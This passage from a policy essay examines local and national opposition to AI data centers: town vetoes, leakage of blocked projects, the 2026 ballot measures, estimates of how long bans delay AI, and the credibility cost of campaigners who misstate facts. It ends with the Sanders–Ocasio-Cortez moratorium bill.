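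Harwood voted to accept a data center campus, as the industry wanted. That should make people who fear AI uncomfortable, because a town with the power to refuse a campus on the world's behalf can also accept one. Harwood's mayor expects the campus to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, and it would be normal for the mayor of a town this size to care more about that than about a small change in the probability of a global disaster.

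A refusal may also push a project onto people with less power to resist it. Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Jacobin* against a moratorium because she expects it to send burdens to places with weaker governments, cheaper labor and fewer environmental safeguards. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Asked about this objection on Democracy Now!, Taylor talked about leverage and about how much AI people want in their lives, but didn't say what would happen to the places that would get the data centers instead.

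The moral importance of leakage, the movement of blocked construction to other places, depends on the objection. If a noisy campus moves from Walt's road to an empty industrial site, the refusal has done some good. If gas turbines move to a poorer town, the refusal has mainly exposed different people to the exhaust. If a company trains the same model in another state, Denise is in as much danger as before.

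The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the power to stop a data center also stops apartments and clean energy. Someone who teaches neighbors to use appeals and zoning challenges against a data center can't prevent them from later using the same methods against a solar farm. Legislators have sometimes dealt with this by overriding towns on particular kinds of building. But Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption, though it worked for housing, is unlikely to work for anything as unpopular as a data center. If that is right, towns could end up with a stronger veto over data centers than over housing. That would limit the damage Tabarrok worries about, but only if opponents get rules written specifically for data centers and don't make every kind of project easier to block.

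In *Why Not NIMBY?*, the philosophers Simon Feldman and Derek Turner defend people who oppose projects near their homes. Roughly, they argue that wanting to protect a place you care about isn't in itself a vice, even if officials sometimes have good reason to overrule you. This is a fair defense of Walt's character, but it doesn't answer Tabarrok, who can think Walt is a decent man and still not want him to have a veto. It also does little to defend Owen, who doesn't live nearby.

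### When a veto over noise becomes a policy on AI

A town that refuses a data center because of noise is protecting its own residents, and people elsewhere lose very little because the developer can build somewhere with fewer neighbors. A refusal meant to slow AI succeeds only if the company doesn't build in another county instead. Its purpose is to change what happens to people who can't vote in the town, and residents who gave their council power over noise haven't obviously given it the authority to do that.

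Worldwide effects can still be a proper reason for a local decision. Suppose a company wants to make chemical weapons outside a small town, using a process that is safe for the neighbors. Few people would say the residents had exceeded their authority if they refused because of what the weapons would do abroad. On Saunders' approach, the refusal would injure nobody, since no foreign buyer had a right to a factory in that town. A town could decline to host an AI campus for the same kind of reason.

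Almost everyone condemns chemical weapons, while many sensible people expect AI to do more good than harm, so defenders of AI will call this comparison unfair. But a town can decline to take part in something without being certain that it is evil, just as a person can refuse a job at an AI company without proving that AI will kill anyone. People who might have benefited from the campus have lost a possible benefit, which is usually a weaker complaint than being put in danger. Their complaint gets stronger if dozens of towns refuse and a useful medicine arrives late as a result.

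A town that only wants no part in AI gets what it wants once the developer leaves. Owen's group, which would follow the developer from county to county, wants to set national policy through local boards. That could be legitimate if each board and its voters understood and agreed to what they were being asked to do. But if a county refuses the campus because of fan noise, nobody there has voted against frontier AI, even if the group counts the refusal that way. An AI-risk campaigner who cites noise to hide her real concern therefore gives up most of the democratic authority that a local decision could have given her cause.

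### Utah, Texas and Pennsylvania

Towns, states and the federal government are all trying to control these decisions, and they often change sides. The Stratos Project, a data center campus that the investor Kevin O'Leary plans for Box Elder County, Utah, shows how hard it can be to say what the local decision was. The developers have cut the site from 40,000 acres to 20,000, but at full size it would still generate about 9 gigawatts, more than double what the whole state uses, according to KPCW's *Stratos Project’s emissions could cause up to 45 premature deaths* (2026). A state agency that supports military projects controls the land. It would use taxes from the campus to pay for National Guard buildings, as FOX 13's *Here are the ties between the Stratos data center* explains.

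The Week quotes a *USA Today* columnist who wrote that officials overrode local opposition, and some of those officials were themselves local. County commissioners approved two resolutions in May 2026 that let the plans proceed. Opponents petitioned for a county vote on the resolutions and failed, and three lawsuits were pending by October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The commissioners also approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, but KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt* reports that it doesn't apply to the Stratos project. Anyone who thinks "the community" should decide has to say whether that means the commissioners or the people who signed the petition.

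O'Leary has claimed that over 90 percent of the protesters don't live in Utah or Box Elder County and that someone is busing them in. Taylor calls this absurd. Even if it were true, some outsiders would have a good reason to come. A study commissioned by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that pollution from Stratos could cause up to 45 premature deaths a year, with effects in Idaho, Wyoming and Colorado. The upper figure assumes that the full 9 gigawatts come from gas plants running at 90 percent of capacity. The first phase is limited to 1.5 gigawatts, and Utah's governor says the developers have committed to using other sources as well. But the water application they filed in October still describes 7.5 gigawatts of gas generation, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. Someone from Idaho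 who is worried about AI could therefore testify about the pollution without mentioning AI, and she would be describing a danger to herself.

Texas has gone from protecting data centers against its counties to considering restrictions of its own. Hood County voted down a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it, according to Mural. Teirstein and Yoder reported that in June 2026 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, recommended that legislators regulate the industry aggressively. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If she gets one, the state could overrule a county that wants a data center, the reverse of what happened in Hood County.

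Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania used to boast about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure in the state. In August 2026 he accused "predatory developers" of bullying local officials and signed an order that sets new requirements for developers and promises towns more say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that his Republican opponent was campaigning to halt data center development. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from the state, has proposed a federal law to protect towns from developers' lawsuits when they refuse data centers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). Such a law might have kept Saline Township from having to settle.

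West Virginia, by contrast, reduced local governments' zoning power over data centers in 2025, while New Hampshire legislators defeated a similar bill in May 2026, Mural reports.

### Can Washington overrule a town?

The Trump administration wants more data centers and has looked for ways around local resistance. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to speed up permits for qualifying projects. The order helps developers who need a federal permit, but it doesn't force a county to rezone farmland. Some in the industry want Congress to go further. In Saxena (2026), *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*, an AT&T executive argues for federal permitting rules that would replace conflicting state ones.

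Federal land offers a more direct route, because a county usually has little control over what the federal government allows there. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), a partisan account based on ProPublica's reporting, says the administration has promoted data centers on public land partly to get past state and local opposition. But the policy began under President Biden. TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'* reports that companies are already developing projects on Army-controlled property in Texas and Utah. In November 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any data center on land run by the Forest Service or the Interior Department. As described, the bill wouldn't cover the Army's land.

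Critics of data centers also support federal power when it helps their cause. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants federal regulators to approve the electricity rates that many utilities charge large data centers, which states normally do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026) contrasts this with a milder bill that the House passed 417 to 3 in September, which would only require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the infrastructure they need. Landsman's Republican opponent preferred to leave decisions to local communities. Most people in these disputes seem to favor whichever level of government is likely to agree with them, rather than hold a settled view about which one should decide.

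Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump can veto what they pass. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Landsman plans to combine his proposals into one large bill covering electricity costs, water, farmland and secrecy agreements. Goodin might leave most of these matters to states or counties. Landsman's list doesn't include the danger from frontier models, which affects everyone.

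### Do forty local votes make a national mandate?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers, though trackers disagree on the exact number. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 and reports that voters favored new limits or requirements in every measure except Harwood's. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives the election site Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry.

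Winning almost everywhere is impressive, particularly if the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, as an opposition group told Capital B. But many of the measures were milder than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six localities that voted for bans, although the rest of its title claims that all ten states voted to ban data centers. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed two of the bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Elsewhere, some measures only required a public hearing before officials approve a project, as Javaid (2026) explains in *From data centers to abortion*. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

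The most common approach was to limit electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts. National Law Review explains that a limit of this size allows what people think of as a normal data center but excludes the giant campuses, although critics doubt that it has a clear technical basis. It would block the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus, however quiet it was, and allow a small building that stores hospital records. The rule is close to ideal for Owen, and it doesn't mention AI. But developers may adapt. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

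These votes don't amount to a national decision about AI. The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country. Nearly half the measures were in Ohio, and more than half came from citizens' initiatives, so they tended to appear where opponents had already organized. Voters also answered different questions. Someone who supports a 180-day pause so her town can write noise rules hasn't said OpenAI should stop training models. And a majority in every town could vote to keep data centers out while hoping another town takes them.

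Polling suggests that most people don't want the buildings elsewhere either. An ABC News poll cited by American Journal News found that 72 percent of Americans oppose building data centers in their own community and 66 percent oppose building more of them anywhere in the United States. If most opponents only wanted the buildings to go elsewhere, the second figure would be far lower. This poll is better evidence of a national mandate than the ballot results, but the mandate is to build fewer data centers, and the earlier evidence on why people object gives little reason to read it as a judgment about catastrophic AI risk. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but it combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill could have given the same answer as Denise.

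There is less polling on which level of government should decide. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of adults opposed data centers in their community and 57 percent supported legal restrictions and limits on power use. Keith Durkin, a professor there, told FOX 2 Detroit that the election results reflected a demand for "greater local control." But people who want a limit may not care whether their town or their state sets it. A better poll would ask separately who should have the final say over a data center's noise and over whether a company may train a more powerful model, because the same person could sensibly answer "the county" to the first question and "Congress" to the second.

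## What does the tactic gain for AI safety, and what does it cost in credibility?

Suppose the hypothetical county rejects the data center campus, and nobody disputes its right to do so. Walt gets a quiet road whatever happens elsewhere. Owen, who opposed the campus because he worries about AI, gains only if the refusal slows AI or helps bring about a policy that does. But neighbors who find out his real reason may be slower to believe the next person who warns them about AI.

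### Five to ten hours

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, says it assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, but he doesn't show the calculation.

Simple assumptions can produce a delay that short. Suppose the world's AI compute triples every year, which means it grows by a tenth of a percent about every eight hours. Suppose also that the state would have had 1 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the year, and that the ban comes too late to stop nine tenths of that. The ban then removes a tenth of a percent of the total, so the world reaches any given amount of compute about eight hours late. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan may have reasoned differently. But any estimate of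 this kind depends on how much compute the state would have added, how much of that a ban can still stop, and how closely AI progress follows compute.

The delay would be longer if the ban lasted longer, if several states acted together, if the state was building more, or if compute was growing more slowly elsewhere. Texas has about 23 percent of the country's planned capacity, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The pause that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised there would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). If pauses continued for another year, Rystad expects the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177.

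That is a loss of 4 percent. If worldwide AI compute were 4 percent lower but still tripled every year, the delay would be about two weeks. Someone who fears AI could reasonably care more about a two-week delay than an eight-hour one, but Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

Pauses mostly affect projects that still need approval, which Rystad puts at only 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects companies to build. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that builders have started about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 states they track, but haven't started most of what is due nationally in 2028. A pause now would therefore have little effect on the models companies train next year, and would be more useful to someone who expects the danger around 2030.

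Opposition hasn't stopped data center construction from growing so far. In the first half of 2026, Data Center Watch counted at least 120 projects that opponents had blocked or delayed. Over roughly the same months, capacity under construction in the United States rose 48 percent, according to figures from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield reported in The National.

Companies use compute to train models and to run them for customers (inference). Masley thinks restrictions on new data centers mostly hurt inference. Suppose a company expected to have 100 units of compute, 30 for training and 70 for customers, and local refusals reduce the total to 90. It can still use 30 for training and leave 60 for customers. AI then becomes slower and more expensive for the public, while the models Masley worries about improve on schedule. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*,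 from the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar point about construction delays in general. Leading companies could keep multiplying their training compute by five each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute. But Epoch AI expects slower growth in total compute to slow progress eventually, partly because companies also need compute for experiments.

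MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect companies to do the opposite. They argue that as supply tightens, training will cost more and be less likely to win customers from a rival, so companies will put their compute into inference, which earns their revenue. They consider the race to train better models foolish, since existing ones are good enough for almost all normal business uses. But they also report that OpenAI and Anthropic are still seeking vast amounts of compute for training. Masley's prediction therefore looks better for now, though it could fail if the companies ran short of money as well.

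### Where blocked projects go

Narayanan's estimate leaves out leakage, which would shorten the delay further. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge gives the example of Singapore, which paused new data center development from 2019 to 2022 over concerns about energy and land. Companies kept building in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

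This suggests leakage, but it doesn't show how much of that building the pause caused, because the companies might have expanded in those countries anyway. Singapore is also a small island with a road to Malaysia, so moving was unusually easy. To measure leakage, a researcher would have to estimate what each country would have built without the pause. If Singapore turned away 100 megawatts and its neighbors built 80 more than they otherwise would have, leakage was 80 percent and the pause prevented 20 megawatts.

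People who want a moratorium also accept that blocking a data center in one place can push it to another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that some developers respond to opposition by targeting nearby districts with weaker protections, and that one project moved across the state line after resistance in Memphis. AI Now sees this as a reason to stop construction everywhere at once, while Purser sees it as a reason to regulate the technology instead.

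Masley says frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of none that local opposition has blocked. These campuses mostly need power and empty land, so companies can often build them far from angry neighbors. Saline Township came close to being a counterexample because it resisted a campus meant for OpenAI. But the township settled after only three weeks, and OpenAI may use the campus to run models rather than train them.

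Opponents could even make frontier training harder to monitor. Masley considers it lucky that training currently needs a few enormous, hot buildings, because that makes training easier to locate. Many of the limits voters passed in November keep out campuses above about 25 megawatts. If companies respond by spreading the work over many small buildings, inspectors will have more sites to check.

Construction could also move abroad. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will more than triple in five years, to 3.3 gigawatts. Some people who fear AI think moving abroad would be worse than building in the United States, because a company that left to avoid local opposition might also escape later American rules on dangerous models. Masley isn't sure whether such a move would be good or bad. The United States has some power to prevent it because the country still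 has considerable influence over the supply of the most advanced chips.

### What a refusal might still achieve

The backlash makes data centers more expensive even where officials approve them, but this may do little to slow frontier AI. According to Rystad Energy, Virginia will require new customers who sign contracts from January to commit to 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or up to $450 million for a 300-megawatt campus. Rystad expects such rules to matter more in the long run than pauses, mainly by discouraging speculative projects. But those projects probably weren't going to train frontier models, and the companies that do train them are among the most able to pay.

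The backlash could also bring AI safety new allies. A reader of Purser's essay defended Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed national moratorium as coalition building. People who worry about the environment or jobs may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign for more housing, which includes libertarians, developers and socialists who sometimes detest one another. This is a good argument for an open alliance, but it doesn't support Owen's approach, because neighbors who never hear him mention AI can't learn from him to take the danger seriously.

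A national halt would be the biggest gain. Masley says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. The idea had little support in Washington when Sanders introduced his bill in March. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes two Democratic senators who attacked the bill, including Mark Warner, who called it "idiocy." A moratorium has more support now. On November 17, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for one, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Nine states that together have 41 percent of planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. But Trump can veto a federal bill, and analysts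 told The National to expect gridlock.

Even a national moratorium might not be enough. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit to warn the public about AI, argues that governments need to control the chips instead. He wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train models and replace them with chips that can only run approved models.

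The reason people give for a pause also affects when it ends. Hinojosa wants to stop approvals until Texas passes laws that protect residents. Rystad notes that most of the winning candidates campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Once legislators have dealt with electricity bills, the case for a pause is much weaker, although AI models are no safer. A campaigner who has talked only about electricity for a year will then have trouble explaining why the pause should continue.

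Purser asks what lawmakers would do with the time a pause gave them. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related complaint from the left, that blocking data centers is a tempting shortcut and doesn't give the public control over how AI develops. Some people who fear AI aren't sure that less compute would make the world safer. If today's methods can't produce superhuman AI, companies are spending enormous sums on a dead end, and a shortage of compute might push them toward a method that works. Others reply that nearly any alternative would also need a lot of compute, which seems more likely.

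These possible gains come from the backlash as a whole. Owen speaking about fan noise for three minutes will rarely decide the vote if a hundred residents have already signed up to complain.

### Why Masley won't go along with the water story

Masley makes the fullest case that the tactic would hurt AI safety, though he calls his opinions "not-super-confident." Much of his case is about people like Carla, who use statistics they know are wrong.

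He starts from how strange the warning about AI sounds. Someone who says AI could kill everyone is asking strangers to consider a claim that resembles science fiction. They can't easily check that claim, but they can check what she says about water. If she has lied about water, they will reasonably suspect that she uses her extreme beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules, or that she no longer listens to people who disagree with her.

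Masley imagines someone in the 1930s who hears that scientists have discovered the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons may be possible. She can't be confident how countries will behave once they have them, so she needs other people to find mistakes in her thinking. If she wins followers with tricks, people with rival theories have as good an excuse to do the same. The public then splits into hostile camps, and by the time the weapons arrive, people are too attached to their side to adjust.

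Masley also expects false statistics to attract people to a movement who are careless about evidence, some of whom will refuse to question the statistics later. He thinks this would be especially bad for AI safety, which depends on good judgment about uncertain questions. He doesn't want to shun people who believed the water story, since anyone can make a mistake and change their mind.

Masley also worries about exaggerated environmental claims that people sincerely believe, because these claims often come with contempt for AI as a useless toy. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot wastes a scandalous amount of energy on trivial answers and that its successors might outthink humanity. People who avoid chatbots for environmental reasons also don't see how quickly the models are improving, and Masley considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. His worry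 is plausible, but if the backlash was teaching many people that AI is useless, the Annenberg poll should have found a bigger change in what they expected of AI.

Masley worries that a moratorium on data centers will crowd out rules on AI models. He imagines one candidate who wants strict regulation of the AI industry to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers. Voters may well think the second is tougher on AI companies. A politician who has supported a moratorium can claim to have done something about AI, and a later bill on frontier models may look unnecessary.

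The evidence on this is mixed so far. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in AI development from the first day of the new Congress, and Casar agreed, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. These politicians evidently don't see opposing data centers as a substitute for regulating models. But the large data center bill that Representative Greg Landsman is planning leaves out frontier models, which is closer to what Masley fears.

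Owen avoids the worst of these criticisms because he tells the truth about the fans. But he supports the kind of local ban that Masley expects to achieve little. Masley also thinks treating people with respect often means telling them clearly what you believe, which Owen hasn't done.

The loss of credibility is a conjecture, which Masley gives good reasons to expect but doesn't measure. One of his readers found it hard to argue that public debate rewards honesty, because people make up stories about effective altruists no matter how careful effective altruists are. But the same reader said the movement's record of being honest and correct had made them more sympathetic to it.

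### Could AI safety become a partisan cause?

Another AI-risk advocate raised a different worry when Sanders announced his plan for a moratorium. The advocate agreed with the concerns Sanders raised in his video, which were lost jobs, threats to democracy and the possibility that AI could escape human control. But the advocate expected the public to see a ban on building data centers as an environmental measure supported by weak claims about water. Opponents could then dismiss later rules on frontier models as left-wing environmentalism presented as safety. The advocate wanted the bill to make a pause in AI seem thinkable, but not to pass.

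Concern about AI and data centers may divide along party lines. In a CNBC poll reported by Business Standard, 65 percent of voters who called them an important or major issue said they had voted for a Democrat for Congress. The poll doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, and Democrats did well generally.

Politicians are harder to sort by party. In November, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his colleagues to act on a list of plans before they lose their majority, and the list included a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Krueger notes that New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, took up the call for a moratorium and won reelection. Greg Abbott imposed a pause in Texas before he lost. Barkin and colleagues found that both parties campaigned on tighter rules.

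Opposition to data centers therefore isn't limited to one party yet. That is only partly reassuring for AI safety, because a Republican who wants a moratorium to lower electricity bills may have no interest in rules for frontier models. If voters hear about AI safety mainly from Sanders, they could see it as a left-wing cause even if they see opposition to data centers as bipartisan.

### Accusations of hidden agendas

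Some critics say that opponents of data centers are helping China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Sanders's bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act," and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, described such a moratorium as "China First," according to Reason. Even if a moratorium would benefit China, that isn't evidence that China organized the opposition. Others have reasoned that a well-organized Chinese government would fund the opponents, so it presumably already does, but governments often miss opportunities, and China would risk discrediting a movement that is doing well without its money. Seven in ten Americans oppose a local data center, so people's attendance at hearings can be explained without foreign funding. Evidence of payments would support the claim that China funds the opponents, but the critics'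 reasoning doesn't provide any.

The charge of left-wing organizing is partly true, but many of the organizers are open about it. Astra Taylor and Saul Levin explained their wider aims in a newspaper. After the election, Sanders accused technology companies of "wrecking the environment, gutting jobs and threatening humanity's future." Purser thinks Sanders's worry about AI is sincere, partly because he has talked with Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But she points out that his statement on the bill began with the environment and electricity costs and came to AI safety last. A hostile reader could accuse him of using safety to sell an environmental program, or the reverse, but neither accusation shows that he is hiding anything, since he states both reasons publicly. Left-wing organizing also doesn't easily explain why Republicans oppose nearby data centers by such a wide margin.

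People who warn about extinction are also suspected of advertising AI. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also promotes its power, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That is some reason to suspect the companies, but advertising is a poor explanation for the views of Krueger, who wants to stop the product, or Masley, who started worrying in 2016. Masley says the most painful sentence he heard last year came from a panelist who asked whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon."

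Critics make these accusations without having caught anyone, so honesty may not offer much protection. Masley corrects false claims, and a sympathetic reader complained that people call him a shill for billionaires anyway. But a proven case would make the accusations much more convincing. If a reporter identified Pete's donor, developers could bring it up at hearings across the country, and people like Walt would have to explain that nobody was paying them.

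### What experiments and older disputes suggest

Owen can take some encouragement from research on moral reframing, which means defending a position with values the audience already holds. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had some Americans read about pollution as a disgusting contamination and others read about the harm people do to nature. Conservatives who read the first message expressed more support for protecting the environment, and the gap between them and liberals largely disappeared. But the researchers didn't tell participants that they had designed the message to appeal to conservatives, so the experiment doesn't show whether reframing damages credibility when the audience finds out.

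*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, is closer to Owen's problem. Participants judged people more harshly for condemning something they secretly did than for lying directly about their own behavior. They didn't think badly of hypocrites who admitted their behavior. The researchers concluded that people dislike hypocrites for giving a false impression of themselves. By analogy, Owen might lose little credibility by mentioning his worry about AI at the start, and much more if somebody else revealed it later. But Owen isn't a hypocrite, so the study is only weak evidence about his case.

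Researchers could test Masley's conjecture directly by showing people a recording of Owen's testimony and randomly varying what they learned about him. Some would hear him name his employer at the start, some would learn it afterward from a reporter, and others would never find out. Another group would watch Carla and then learn that her water figure was false. A week later, everyone would read a warning about AI from a scientist with no connection to either speaker. If people who had caught Carla lying took that warning less seriously, the result would support Masley's conjecture. If they distrusted only Carla, the harm to AI safety would be much smaller than Masley fears.

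Earlier disputes over technology don't all support him either. In the early 1960s, a California utility planned a nuclear plant at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco. Opponents first objected mainly that it would spoil a beautiful headland, but the campaign shifted to radiation and earthquakes, which alarmed more people. Geologists then found a fault at the reactor site, and the utility gave up in 1964. Some campaigners may have cared more about the scenery than the danger, but the earthquake argument was a good one, and people had reason to be glad that someone made it.

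The campaign against genetically modified crops is more awkward for Masley, because it suggests that a movement can be wrong about one of its main claims and still get its way for years. Many opponents claimed that the crops endangered people's health. In 2016 the U.S. National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than conventional ones. Yet in 2015 more than half of the European Union's members had opted out of growing them.

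But those campaigners mostly needed governments to keep rejecting one kind of product. People who fear AI want governments to judge which models are dangerous and to reach agreements with rivals such as China. For that, they need the trust of experts and officials, who are especially likely to notice a false figure about water.

### Does a large enough risk excuse a lie?

Carla might admit that she lied but argue that the lie was worth it because of its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If AI could kill eight billion people, even a tiny reduction in that risk saves many lives on average, and a false figure at a county hearing seems trivial by comparison.

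The numbers in this example are invented, except for the eight-hour delay, which falls within Narayanan's range. Suppose a full year of delay would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to learn how to control AI. Eight hours is slightly less than a thousandth of a year, so it would save about 73,000 lives on average. If Carla's lie has a one in 100 chance of changing the vote, it saves about 730. This is generous to her, because Narayanan's estimate was for a statewide ban and assumed that companies wouldn't rebuild the blocked capacity elsewhere. If they rebuilt 90 percent of it, her lie would save about 73.

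The estimate that her lie would save 73 lives ignores the chance that someone will catch her. Suppose that chance is one in ten. Suppose exposure would lower the probability of a treaty on dangerous AI by one in 10,000, and the treaty would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points. The lie would then cause 4,000 deaths on average, far more than it would prevent even with no leakage. On these numbers, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 0.2 percent. The real chance is probably much higher, because the correct water figure is in the developer's own application.

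Someone else could choose different numbers and get the opposite answer. The answer depends on whether lying or keeping people's trust does more to reduce the danger. It doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, because if twice as many lives were at stake, both the lives saved by the lie and the lives lost through broken trust would double. People who argue from high stakes usually count only the lives saved.

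Carla should also compare lying with her best honest option, rather than with staying at home. She could talk about the noise, as Owen does. If doing so were half as likely as lying to change the vote, her lie would save only about 365 additional lives before leakage, and she would still be taking the whole risk of exposure.

People with very different beliefs about AI could reason in the same way. Suppose the developer's representative believes that advanced AI will one day prevent half of all deaths, and that his project would bring it eight hours sooner. About 170,000 people die worldwide every day, or roughly 57,000 every eight hours, so he would expect the project to save about 28,000 lives. If a false promise about water has a one in 100 chance of rescuing the project, he can calculate that the lie would save an average of 280 lives. Someone who thinks that falling behind China would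 mean centuries of tyranny could justify almost anything in this way.

If all of them lie whenever they calculate that it will help, the board can't trust anyone's figures, and Carla's lie stops working too. Masley makes this point when he says that luring people in with false statistics burns "the commons," the shared trust that lets people with extreme and opposing beliefs argue at all. Carla can't justify an exception for herself by saying she is right about AI, because the others would say they are right too, and the board can't tell who is. She can't be certain either, and by lying she has made it harder for anyone to correct her.

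This doesn't mean lying is always wrong. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding. That lie might save a particular person at once, and the murderer has no right to the information. But Carla's neighbors are entitled to know how much water the campus would use. If her lie works, they may give up years of tax revenue to delay AI by a few hours and never learn that this was the purpose.

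## How can AI risk be argued openly in these disputes?

One honest way for Carla to oppose the campus was to say that her real worry was AI risk. A planning board might have to ignore that worry if it fell outside the zoning criteria, but legislators aren't limited to those criteria. The best-known attempt to stop data centers while naming AI risk as a reason is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026.

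### What the moratorium bill would do

Many bills begin with findings, which have no legal force but put the sponsors' reasons on record. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Of the ten examples that follow, six are wholly or partly about jobs, and only one, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out," is plainly about extinction. The last is about the electricity that a data center in Louisiana will use, but water and noise don't come up. A second finding quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause, including the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

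The bill covers any data center that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any data center above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid to cool individual components. The invented 300-megawatt campus would count. A 15-megawatt building that trained models could count too, so a company couldn't be sure of avoiding the bill by building small, although that would work under many of the limits voters passed in November. A 30-megawatt building that stores hospital records would be exempt if its racks were low-power and air-cooled, but not if its owner switched to liquid cooling. Nat Purser, who criticized the moratorium in Asterisk, thinks this definition is far too broad because ordinary cloud data centers can have the same features. She puts AI at about a quarter of all data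 center work in 2025.

The bill would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade any data center it covers. That is stricter than the state pauses, which mostly affect projects still waiting for approval. Work would stop on half-built campuses like the one in Saline Township. Depending on what "upgrading" means, a company might also have to stop replacing old chips in a building it already runs.

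To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws on three subjects:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, partly to ensure that they don't threaten "the future of humanity."
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and there would have to be policies to prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers couldn't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to approve or reject them.

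One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Neither protecting people's electricity bills nor strict safety testing would be enough. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are a public promise that wouldn't bind it.

The approval requirement doesn't fully address fears like Denise's. A company needs approval before it releases a product, but a model could escape human control earlier, while the company is still training or testing it.

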